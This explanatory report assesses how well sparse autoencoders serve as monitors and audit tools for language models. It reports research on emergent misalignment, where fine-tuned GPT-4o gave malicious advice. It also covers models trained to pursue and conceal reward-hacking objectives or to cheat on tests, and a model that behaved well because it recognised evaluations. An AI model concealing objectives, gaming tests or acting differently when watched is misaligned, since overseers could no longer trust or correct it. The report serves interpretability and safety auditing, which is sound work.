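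The team used layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 5 to 20 latents separated familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

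However, SAEs had already helped the raw probes by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. The team then removed formatting differences that a raw probe would probably have learned as shortcuts.

### What chat data changed

The study began with the chat-model SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, which had not been trained on conversations. Training new SAEs only on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the raw probe. Chat data therefore helped in a 9-billion-parameter model, as it had for the refusal direction in a much smaller one.

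Resetting some latents before fine-tuning, to free them for new concepts, had no clear effect on detection. Neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, even with many repeats. These results give little reason to expect that a few thousand well-chosen examples will produce the missing latent, but Smith and colleagues warn that their test may have been too noisy to show a difference.

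They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions, which shows how much relevant information the SAEs lose. The table gives the drop in score compared with a probe on raw activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar prompts. It seems to have done more to gather the concept into fewer latents than to restore missing information.

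The study, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring puzzling model behaviour. They wanted future SAE research to focus on why SAEs fail at practical tasks rather than on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. They thought linear probes were already practical for monitoring that needs little compute. Google DeepMind nonetheless released *Gemma Scope 2* nine months later, with chat SAEs fine-tuned as the study had advised.

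A reader of the study objected that the test measures agreement with human labels, while a latent might track the model's own, slightly different concept of harm. Such a latent would match the labels less well than a probe trained on them, but it might predict the model's behavior better. The reader suggested testing whether latents can predict a refusal from part of a prompt. That would be a fairer test of whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, but a monitor for misuse still has to follow the human definition of harm.

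### Answerability across five datasets

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies answerability, meaning whether a model recognises that it can answer a question. This is a useful test of generalisation because questions can be unanswerable for very different reasons.

| Dataset | Test examples | Why a question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
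| IDK | 484 | The same, in the style of SQuAD |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with another example's passage |
| Equations | 2,000 | One variable has no given value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks the age of an invented person |

The team used *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 131,000 latents for layers 20 and 31 of the Gemma 2 chat model. They used 2,000 SQuAD examples to find the latents whose value on the last token best predicted whether a question was answerable. At layer 31, the best latents were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on raw activations.

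Results varied across the other datasets. Several latents and the raw probe did well on equations, and a few latents matched the raw probe on IDK, but the latents did badly on BoolQ. On celebrities, a few latents did considerably better than the raw probe, which did badly. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions had little effect, so the difficulty came from the new kinds of question.

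The raw probes were less reliable in the answerability study than in the harmful-intent study. Heindrich and colleagues trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD. The probes pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A raw probe that scores almost perfectly on one set of new jailbreaks may therefore still be unreliable on other unfamiliar prompts.

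When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent for each one that was more than 80% accurate. Luck can't explain this, because if the predictions of all 131,000 latents were random on the 600 celebrity questions, the best latent would be right only about 59% of the time. They conclude that good latents exist and that the standard search misses them.

Those latents may not represent answerability, though. A latent for famous people would do well on the celebrity questions, and one for undefined symbols would do well on the equations. The team suspects that the layer-20 SAE has latents specifically for knowledge about celebrities. Latents found with BoolQ also did poorly on most other datasets. We would expect this pattern if the SAE has several narrow latents and no general one for answerability.

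### Few labels, unbalanced classes and shifted text

Anyone building a detector for a rare danger will have few labelled examples, far more harmless cases than harmful ones, and real prompts that differ from the examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested all three conditions on 113 yes/no classification tasks. They trained probes on 16 or 128 latents from *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which ranged from 16,000 to a million latents, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

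They measured how much SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without them. Choosing on validation data prevents SAE probes from looking good just because someone picked the best of many test scores.

With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks using validation data.

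To test shifted text, the team changed eight tasks, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probe they compared with logistic regression on raw activations often did worse. In one task, a latent for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude, however, worked in every language tested. A latent's description alone therefore doesn't show how far it will generalise.

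Using layer 20 for every task may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. In the discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers' summary, a reader pointed out that another layer might represent a concept with just a few latents. A raw probe is less affected by a poor layer because it can combine many weak signals. Someone replied that this does favour raw probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

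A 5% share of positives is still far higher than the share of dangerous requests in most real traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a more extreme case, with 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best types of probe, using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC for spam emails by 0.045 on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 9 percentage points more spam. For dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, using 340 negative examples raised the AUROC by 0.055.

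The benefit did not clearly carry over to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the detection rate fell by 3 points. Extra harmless examples are easy to add and worth using, but they don't solve the problem of unfamiliar prompts.

### Finding out why a latent fails

An SAE detector can fail on new prompts for at least four reasons. The SAE may have no latent for the concept, its latent may be too narrow, the reconstruction may have lost the information, or the search may have chosen the wrong latents. The tests below can distinguish these causes if a probe on raw activations works on the new prompts. If the probe fails too, the chosen layer may not contain the information in a usable form.

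| Explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Train the same probe on raw activations and on full reconstructions | Only the raw probe works |
| Poor selection | Search all latents again, with labels for the new prompts | A latent works on both old and new prompts |
| Latent too narrow | Run the same search, then try each good latent on the other prompts | Different latents work on different prompts |
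| No latent | Run the same search | No latent works on the new prompts, although a probe on the reconstructions does |

The labels used in the second search can't also measure how good the detector is, so this takes two sets of new prompts.

In the harmful-intent study, lost information explains only part of the failure. On the training prompts, a probe's score fell by less than 0.001 when it used the reconstructions, yet no single latent could fit those prompts. Poor selection of latents is also unlikely to explain the failure, since the team had thousands of labels and two ways of choosing groups of latents gave similar results. The concept was probably spread across many latents. Information loss matters more on unfamiliar prompts, where the probe's score fell by about 0.05. Similarly, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that adding more typos to text increased both an SAE's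 reconstruction error and the number of spurious concepts.

The French test suggests that the latent is narrow, because the team tried the same latent on translations of one phrase. They also tested whether irrelevant latents had made the probe less accurate. A language model ranked the eight chosen latents by relevance, and the team dropped those that seemed unrelated to the task. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

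The risk of choosing a poor latent is greater when there are few labelled examples. If 131,072 latents each classified examples at random, with a 50% chance of being right, about 128 would classify all ten examples in a set of ten correctly. Real latents are inactive most of the time, so the true number will differ, but a handful of labels can't identify one latent among so many. Latents are usually ranked by the difference in their average activation between the two classes, which can also favour a latent with large activations over one that separates the classes better.

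Token position causes similar mistakes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a probe on the last token with the estimated effects of switching off single latents. In almost every case where the probe implied little or no effect but the estimated effect was not negligible, the latent was never active on the last token. Heindrich and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both searched on the last token in their main tests, so they could have missed such latents.

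An SAE can also miss a concept either because it has no direction for it or because its encoder fails to use the direction it has. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept each SAE's decoder directions but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse combination of directions separately for each activation. They tested this on synthetic data with known concepts, in combinations that had not occurred in training. A new jailbreak may similarly combine familiar elements in a new way.

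Replacing the encoder hardly helped, but running FISTA with the true directions gave about 97% accuracy. The SAEs had therefore learned the wrong directions, and training on more data of the same kind didn't fix this. It is unclear whether the same holds in language models, where nobody knows the true directions. On eight classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained with FISTA averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for raw probes and 94.6% for SAE probes, but those tasks used familiar text.

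### Are SAEs better at discovery?

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that these negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong task. In a detection task, people specify the concept in advance and can train a probe for it. A probe on latents is at a disadvantage there, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful when people don't know which concept to look for and need a list of candidates.

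One example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They tested these descriptions as hypotheses, and more of them were statistically significant than with methods that did not use an SAE. In another example, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and its latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word.

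The question-mark latent in the harmful-intent study was a discovery of this kind. Another was a latent for ungrammatical text, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that some sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. They later found that logistic regression could reveal the same problem, but the SAE had made it easier to notice.

A latent used for discovery can also have some faults that would ruin a monitor. Once people have used it to form a hypothesis, they can label the texts themselves and test the hypothesis without the latent, so it doesn't matter much if the latent misses some examples or works only in English. Peng, Movva and colleagues are right that this can catch false discoveries.

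For harmful intent, labelled prompts and a probe on raw activations showed that the SAE lacked a good latent, and the probe could take its place. When nobody knows what to look for, there are no labels to reveal a missing latent. Discovery therefore depends even more than detection on what the SAE's training data contained.

The latents Peng, Movva and colleagues list show how closely dictionaries follow their data. The SAE for headlines had latents for protests, cats and how-to questions. One trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for postal reform, North Dakota and people named Katie or Kathryn. The researchers also trained the headline SAE on the kind of text they wanted to explain. An auditor who uses a web-trained SAE to look for hidden goals in a chat model doesn't have that advantage. The rabbit example isn't very reassuring either, because rabbits are common in ordinary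 text.

An unsuccessful search should reassure an auditor less when the SAE's latent coverage is low. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and would certainly notice a latent for it if the SAE had one. If the SAE has latents for 60% of such tendencies, about the share of London boroughs that had latents in Claude, finding nothing lowers the probability to 29%. If it has latents for only 8%, the probability falls only to 48%.

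The lower figure is plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in synthetic data, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Coverage in a real model could be much better or worse. Searching several SAEs may help, since the dictionaries of Ghosh and colleagues differed so much. However, SAEs trained on the same web text may all lack the same rare concepts.

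In a comment on the harmful-intent study, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it expects people to believe. If the answers are always the same, labels can't separate the two, so an ordinary probe is of little use. An SAE might still have separate latents for the two, but only if its training data included cases in which they differ.

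## Misaligned models: what dictionaries trained on ordinary text found

Some searches have succeeded even though the SAE's training data probably contained few or no examples of the target behaviour. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which used an SAE trained only on pretraining-style documents to find a latent closely tied to misbehaviour in a chat model.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained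 on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

The team trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. Its training data was 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, in contexts of 1,024 tokens. The team used pretraining text because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied the SAE, without retraining it, to the chat model.

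To find the relevant latents, they ran the chat model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. For each latent $j$ they computed

$$\Delta_j = \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{f}_j$ is the latent's average strength over all tokens outside the system message. They averaged $\Delta_j$ over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and numbered the latents by the size of the increase. Averaging over tokens favours latents that stay active through a passage over those active on only a few control tokens.

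Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment, and the team named it "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples in OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), include German servicemen joking about their wartime attacks and a schemer in fan fiction. The latent is often most active on tokens that don't themselves reveal the speaker's character, so it seems to track what kind of person is speaking more than particular words.

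In chats, the same latent is strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without morals. Its peak activity separated these jailbreaks from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with 0.93. A latent learned from documents therefore kept much of its meaning in the chat model. Some latents in Claude similarly responded both to discussion of a concept and to examples of it.

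### Testing the latent's causal role

An increase in activity could be a by-product of fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to every token's activation at the middle layer. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment in the original GPT-4o, they tried 15 strengths each and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Ten latents remained at the end.

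Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The second result is more convincing, because the team had picked the ten latents for their effect on the original model, and picking the best of 1,000 will always produce some high scores. Subtracting the direction removed almost all the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but only part of it in the model trained on bad legal advice.

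Another test helps to explain why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. When the team added the latent's direction to the original model, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting the correct answers in almost every good one. Training on wrong answers can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like a disreputable character, and the model then picks up that character's other habits too.

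The latent's activity also rose before the misalignment score did. When the team mixed good and bad examples in various proportions, the latent became substantially more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The toxic persona latent does not account for all of the misbehaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. None of the ten latents reproduced the whole pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activity had fallen most and found several that made misaligned models behave better when strengthened. Many of these caused little misalignment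 when suppressed, so a search for latents that become more active and can cause misalignment would miss them.

The toxic persona was also not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, although some of these models gave misaligned replies. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect, because the replies appeared along with general incoherence and mostly disappeared when they excluded incoherent models.

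### A search without the revealing prompts

The 44 prompts gave the team a large advantage because they were already known to bring out the behaviour. To see what an auditor could find without those prompts, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The table compares the two rankings for six of the ten latents.

| Latent | Rank with revealing prompts | Rank with fine-tuning data |
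|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |

The four most important latents stayed in the top 100 of 2.1 million, a list short enough for a person to read. This is encouraging, because an auditor would normally have the fine-tuning data. But the auditor would still have to recognise that a latent for villains' speech matters more than the 57 above it. The steering tests can't help with that unless the auditor already has prompts for measuring the bad behaviour.

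Wang and colleagues describe their study as a fairly easy audit. The behaviour was known and easy to grade, the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and the misaligned representations were likely to be among the largest changes. They expect that longer training might alter the model too much for a standard SAE and require other tools, such as crosscoders.

### Blind audits

A blind audit is harder because the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted) and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective.

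This result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't measure how much an SAE contributed. Measuring that requires running the same audit with and without the SAE, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor.

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have hidden behaviours. They made one version for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in each condition. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was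 right.

For the SAE tool, the team ran the model on 50 general questions and collected the 50 most active latents on each token at layer 50. A language model then discarded latents for syntax and tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent received descriptions of the remaining latents.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The SAE helped little with any of the four types of model.

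The SAE did make a clear difference in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where it used latents for regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. But the SAE wasn't necessary here either, because two of the tools that only needed to sample text from the model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

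These low success rates don't necessarily mean low coverage. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, and the agent responded by asking ordinary questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up on this clue. But the latents described the setting and not the cheating, so the dictionary may also have contributed to the failure.

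The choice of questions probably mattered too. Another model gave only positive feedback, but only to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped reveal this. General questions would be unlikely to make such a model represent Anthropic staff. If they didn't, even a perfect latent for the behaviour would have stayed inactive on all 50 questions.

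The SAE tool also had no earlier version of the model for comparison. It ranked latents by how active they were, whereas OpenAI ranked them by how much their activity changed after fine-tuning. The most active latents in any model mostly describe the text it is processing, so the change is likely to be a much better guide to what fine-tuning did. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test an SAE this way, so their comparison is only weak evidence of how well OpenAI's method would have worked on the 56 models.

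### Test recognition in system cards

Developers have also begun to use SAE latents to assess their own models before release. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. One use is to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, gives a detailed example. Researchers compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one on scenarios that offered an opportunity for misconduct. They ranked latents by how much their average activity per token had increased between the two snapshots, and picked out four:

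- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content and entities
- machine-generated text
- rationalism and AI safety, which responds to websites such as LessWrong as well as to discussions of AI safety

None of these labels refers to a model noticing that it is being tested. Together they nearly describe this, since a test scenario is an invented story, often machine-written, about a subject that AI safety researchers discuss. The team also studied six latents that they found less systematically. Two of them, one for living in a simulation or dream and one for tests from fate or God, also represent ideas that people have written about for a very long time.

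Choosing the four latents took judgement. Across four sets of misconduct scenarios, they filled only 10 of the 40 places in the lists of latents that had increased most. Other places held latents for colons in data files, word fragments and programming syntax. Someone who had never thought of test recognition might have noticed nothing in the same lists.

The researchers then suppressed each latent and watched how the model behaved. On 100 scenarios, the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the chosen latents made it mention tests less often, and with some of them it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and caused no misbehaviour. The effect varied between scenarios, and the model never misbehaved in a set about financial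 crime.

The four latents were much worse at detecting misconduct. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and checked whether the latents could predict which ones would contain misconduct. Among responses that did not mention testing, the latents did only slightly better than chance. So strongly suppressing a latent can change a behaviour even when the latent is a poor monitor for it.

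Other evidence would have revealed much of this without an SAE. The model usually wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers also computed four directions, each the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one that called a scenario real and one that called it fictional. Suppressing these directions had similar effects. The SAE was mainly useful for suggesting that the researchers look at fakery and fiction, which they could probably have thought of anyway.

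Some of the latents that rose on ordinary chats had very specific labels, such as the colon after "Human:" at the start of a conversation. The dictionary may well have been trained on a lot of chat text, so its success is weaker evidence than OpenAI's that training on ordinary documents is enough.

Similar work has continued in 2026. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE latents as practical tools, alongside methods such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the SAE for Claude Mythos Preview came from about two-thirds of the way through the model and from a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Its latents include ones for strategic manipulation, stealthy investigation,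 and guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) also includes a section analyzing the model's internals.

To judge coverage, a reader of a system card needs to know the layer and snapshot, and also which texts and token positions the SAE was trained on.

### Why these searches worked

In the two detailed successes, the dictionary contained a common human concept close to the rare machine behaviour. Assistants that turn malicious after training on bad car advice must be almost absent from pretraining documents, but villains, sarcastic advice and dishonest schemers are common in fiction and on forums. If the $1/N$ rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to GPT-4o, a concept would need to appear about 65,000 times in the SAE's 136 billion training tokens to have roughly an even chance of getting its own latent, and vile remarks by fictional villains must appear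 far more often than that.

This also fits the weaker results for refusal, because ordinary documents have nothing like the control tokens after a request, whereas a villain's speech can fill many pages of a novel. But the two cases differ in more than the kind of concept, since the OpenAI SAE had 64 times as many latents as the Qwen SAEs.

The prompts used in the search also have to elicit the concept. OpenAI's 44 prompts did this directly, and Anthropic used scenarios designed to tempt the model. Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts then removes most of the latent activation caused by the prompts themselves. A monitor doesn't have this comparison. The toxic-persona latent would be active if a user pasted in a chapter of a crime novel, whether or not anything was wrong with the model.

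By the same reasoning, such searches could fail if a behaviour has no familiar human counterpart, or if its nearest counterpart is so broad that nobody sees the connection. They could also fail if the auditor never asks the kind of question that brings the behaviour out, as probably happened with the model that flattered Anthropic staff.

### Successes without a denominator

These cases don't show that dictionaries trained on ordinary text usually cover dangerous behaviour, because researchers are more likely to write up a search that found a striking latent than one that found nothing. Suppose one group makes 10 searches with dictionaries that cover half of all dangerous behaviours, and another makes 100 searches with dictionaries that cover 5%. If each group publishes only its successes, both will report about five, and readers won't be able to tell which group's dictionaries cover more.

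*AuditBench* avoids this problem because the team chose the models before running the agent, and counted the failures. But its success rates depend on the questions and the agent's skill as well as the SAE. The London boroughs test on Claude comes closer to measuring coverage alone, but coverage of place names is a poor guide to how often an SAE would cover a hidden objective.

A search also gives little sign that a latent is missing. If OpenAI's dictionary had lacked the toxic-persona latent, sarcasm latents would still have ranked near the top and steering with them would still have caused some misalignment, so the researchers might reasonably have concluded that the model had become sarcastic.

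Comparing two versions of a model is one way to detect gaps in a dictionary. The average change in activations between them is a direction, like the refusal direction, and its reconstruction can be compared with the original in the same way. If the latents left a large part of the change unexplained, that would suggest the dictionary lacks something. This check would not identify what is missing, and a good reconstruction would not prove good coverage.

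## A coverage check worked through with numbers

A team can use a few hundred labelled prompts to learn a good deal about whether its own dictionary covers the context it worries about, which it can't learn from published successes. In this invented example, an SAE has 32,768 latents and is trained on 400 million tokens, or 800,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. The context is a user asking for help to hide a safety defect from inspectors. It occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and marks one token each time, the control token after the request, where a chat model can represent its judgement of what it has read.

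### Eight examples in 400 million tokens

At that rate the training data contains about 8 examples, or one token in 50 million. By the $1/N$ rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the request has an even chance of getting a latent if it occurs roughly once per 32,768 tokens and no latents are dead. The data would need about 12,200 occurrences, 1,500 times as many as it contains, so the request would have to appear in about 1.5% of all prompts. If only the autoencoder's width changed, it would need about 50 million alive latents to give the request the same chance.

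The threshold is an empirical rule for named concepts such as chemical elements, and nobody has shown that it holds for kinds of request. With a 1,500-fold shortfall, the conclusion would stand even if the threshold were off by a factor of ten. A threefold shortfall would be weak evidence, because an error in the threshold could easily account for it.

The usual averages would not reveal the problem. Suppose the SAE fails on every token of the affected prompts, not just the control token. These prompts hold 0.001% of all tokens. If FVU is 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere, and activations vary equally in both, the total is

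$$0.99999 \times 0.2 + 0.00001 \times 1.0 = 0.200008$$

The failure raises FVU by 0.000008, which is too small to show in a paper that reports FVU to two or three decimal places. If the SAE fails only on the control token, the increase is 500 times smaller.

An ordinary test set probably won't contain the context at all. The earlier formula for a feature missing from a sample applies to prompts too. If the context occurs in a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts reaches 95% when

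$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If such a request occurs in one prompt in 100,000, the team would need to search 300,000 random prompts to be fairly sure of finding at least one example, and about 10 million to find 100. The team therefore has to write or collect its test examples. By the same calculation, if someone reads 10,000 random prompts and finds no such request, it could still occur in as many as one prompt in 3,300.

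### Six tests

The team writes 200 of these requests and 200 harmless ones that match them in length, format and vocabulary, such as questions about how to report a defect to inspectors. It uses half of each set to find latents and fit probes, and tests on the other half.

| Test | Measure | Control | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the slice | Training prompts and tokens with the context | Planted examples, to check that the search finds them | A dedicated latent is unlikely |
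| 2. Reconstruct the slice | FVU and prediction loss, by position and layer | Matched harmless prompts | The SAE loses part of these activations |
| 3. Reconstruct a known direction | Cosine similarity, and how many latents it takes | A direction for a common concept | The SAE loses the concept or scatters it over many latents |
| 4. Measure sensitivity | Share of fresh paraphrases that activate the latent | Matched harmless prompts | An inactive latent doesn't show that the context is absent |
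| 5. Retrain the SAE | Whether the latent returns with another seed or width | A latent for a common concept | The latent depends on chance or on dictionary size |
| 6. Probe raw activations | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | The same probe with shuffled labels | The layer may not hold the information |

The sixth test is much cheaper than the fifth, so it makes sense to run it before retraining anything.

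### Counting and reconstructing the slice

A text classifier can do most of the counting, but a person has to read what it flags. If it catches 90% of the requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts, it will flag about 7 real examples and 800 false alarms.

The count has to come from the text, not from the SAE's latents. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar-sounding measure for judging datasets, called Feature Activation Coverage. It measures what share of the task-relevant latents active in a large reference collection are also active in a smaller dataset. The score correlated strongly (0.95) with how well models performed after fine-tuning on the data. But a concept without a latent isn't counted in either collection, so a dataset can score 100% even when the SAE lacks that concept.

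For the second test, the team should compare tokens at the same position and with similar norms, because a few extreme tokens can outweigh all the others. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The study left out tokens whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median. That cut-off is sensible for computing an average, but a team using it should check that it doesn't remove the control token they want to monitor.

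Papers also normalize the error differently. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* divides it by the activations' squared length, while FVU divides it by their variance around the mean. If the mean accounts for half the average squared length, an FVU of 0.2 corresponds to an error of 0.1 under the paper's definition. Using one overall mean for every slice keeps the results comparable.

"Loss recovered" also depends on the baseline. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a baseline that replaces each activation with the dataset's mean vector, whereas the refusal comparison set activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.3 with reconstructions, 5.0 with the mean vector and 10.0 with zeros. The same reconstructions then score 90% against the mean baseline and 96% against the zero baseline.

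In the example, the team should replace only the control token's activation and measure the loss on the first few tokens of the reply, because a rise of 1.0 on five tokens becomes a rise of only 0.01 when averaged over 500.

A good result on this test isn't enough to establish coverage, though a poor one is informative. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies well, even ones outside the range of their training data. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar problem in 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data built from known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered the full set of features, and the closest latent to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7.

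Latent activity can also show that a slice is unlike the training data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must meet, such as that no latent is active only when some other latent is. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data and increasingly failed them on more distant data. If the team's SAE meets them on ordinary prompts but fails them on the defect requests, its latents may not mean the same thing on those requests.

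The third test applies the refusal-direction method of Kissane and colleagues to the team's own requests. The team should first compute the direction twice, once on each half of its examples. If the two versions have a cosine similarity of only 0.3, the direction is mostly noise, and it hardly matters whether the SAE reproduces it.

### Does the latent respond to new wording?

If the team finds a latent that seems to match the request, they next need to find out how often it fails to activate on such requests. They can't learn this from the texts that activate the latent most, because that list leaves out every text on which it stayed inactive.

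Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent from a sample of 2 million tokens.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for similar texts.
3. Run the original model and its SAE on 10 new texts.
4. Record the share on which the latent is active, which is its sensitivity.

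The language model isn't given a description of the latent. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because automatic descriptions were sometimes too general.

Most latents did well in a *Gemma Scope* SAE with a million latents. But of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. A latent with a clear meaning can therefore be inactive in most of the cases it seems to represent.

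Most of the misses were not caused by bad test texts. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. However, three of eight interpretable latents with a sensitivity of zero may have failed because the new texts began with the relevant words, so the model had no earlier context.

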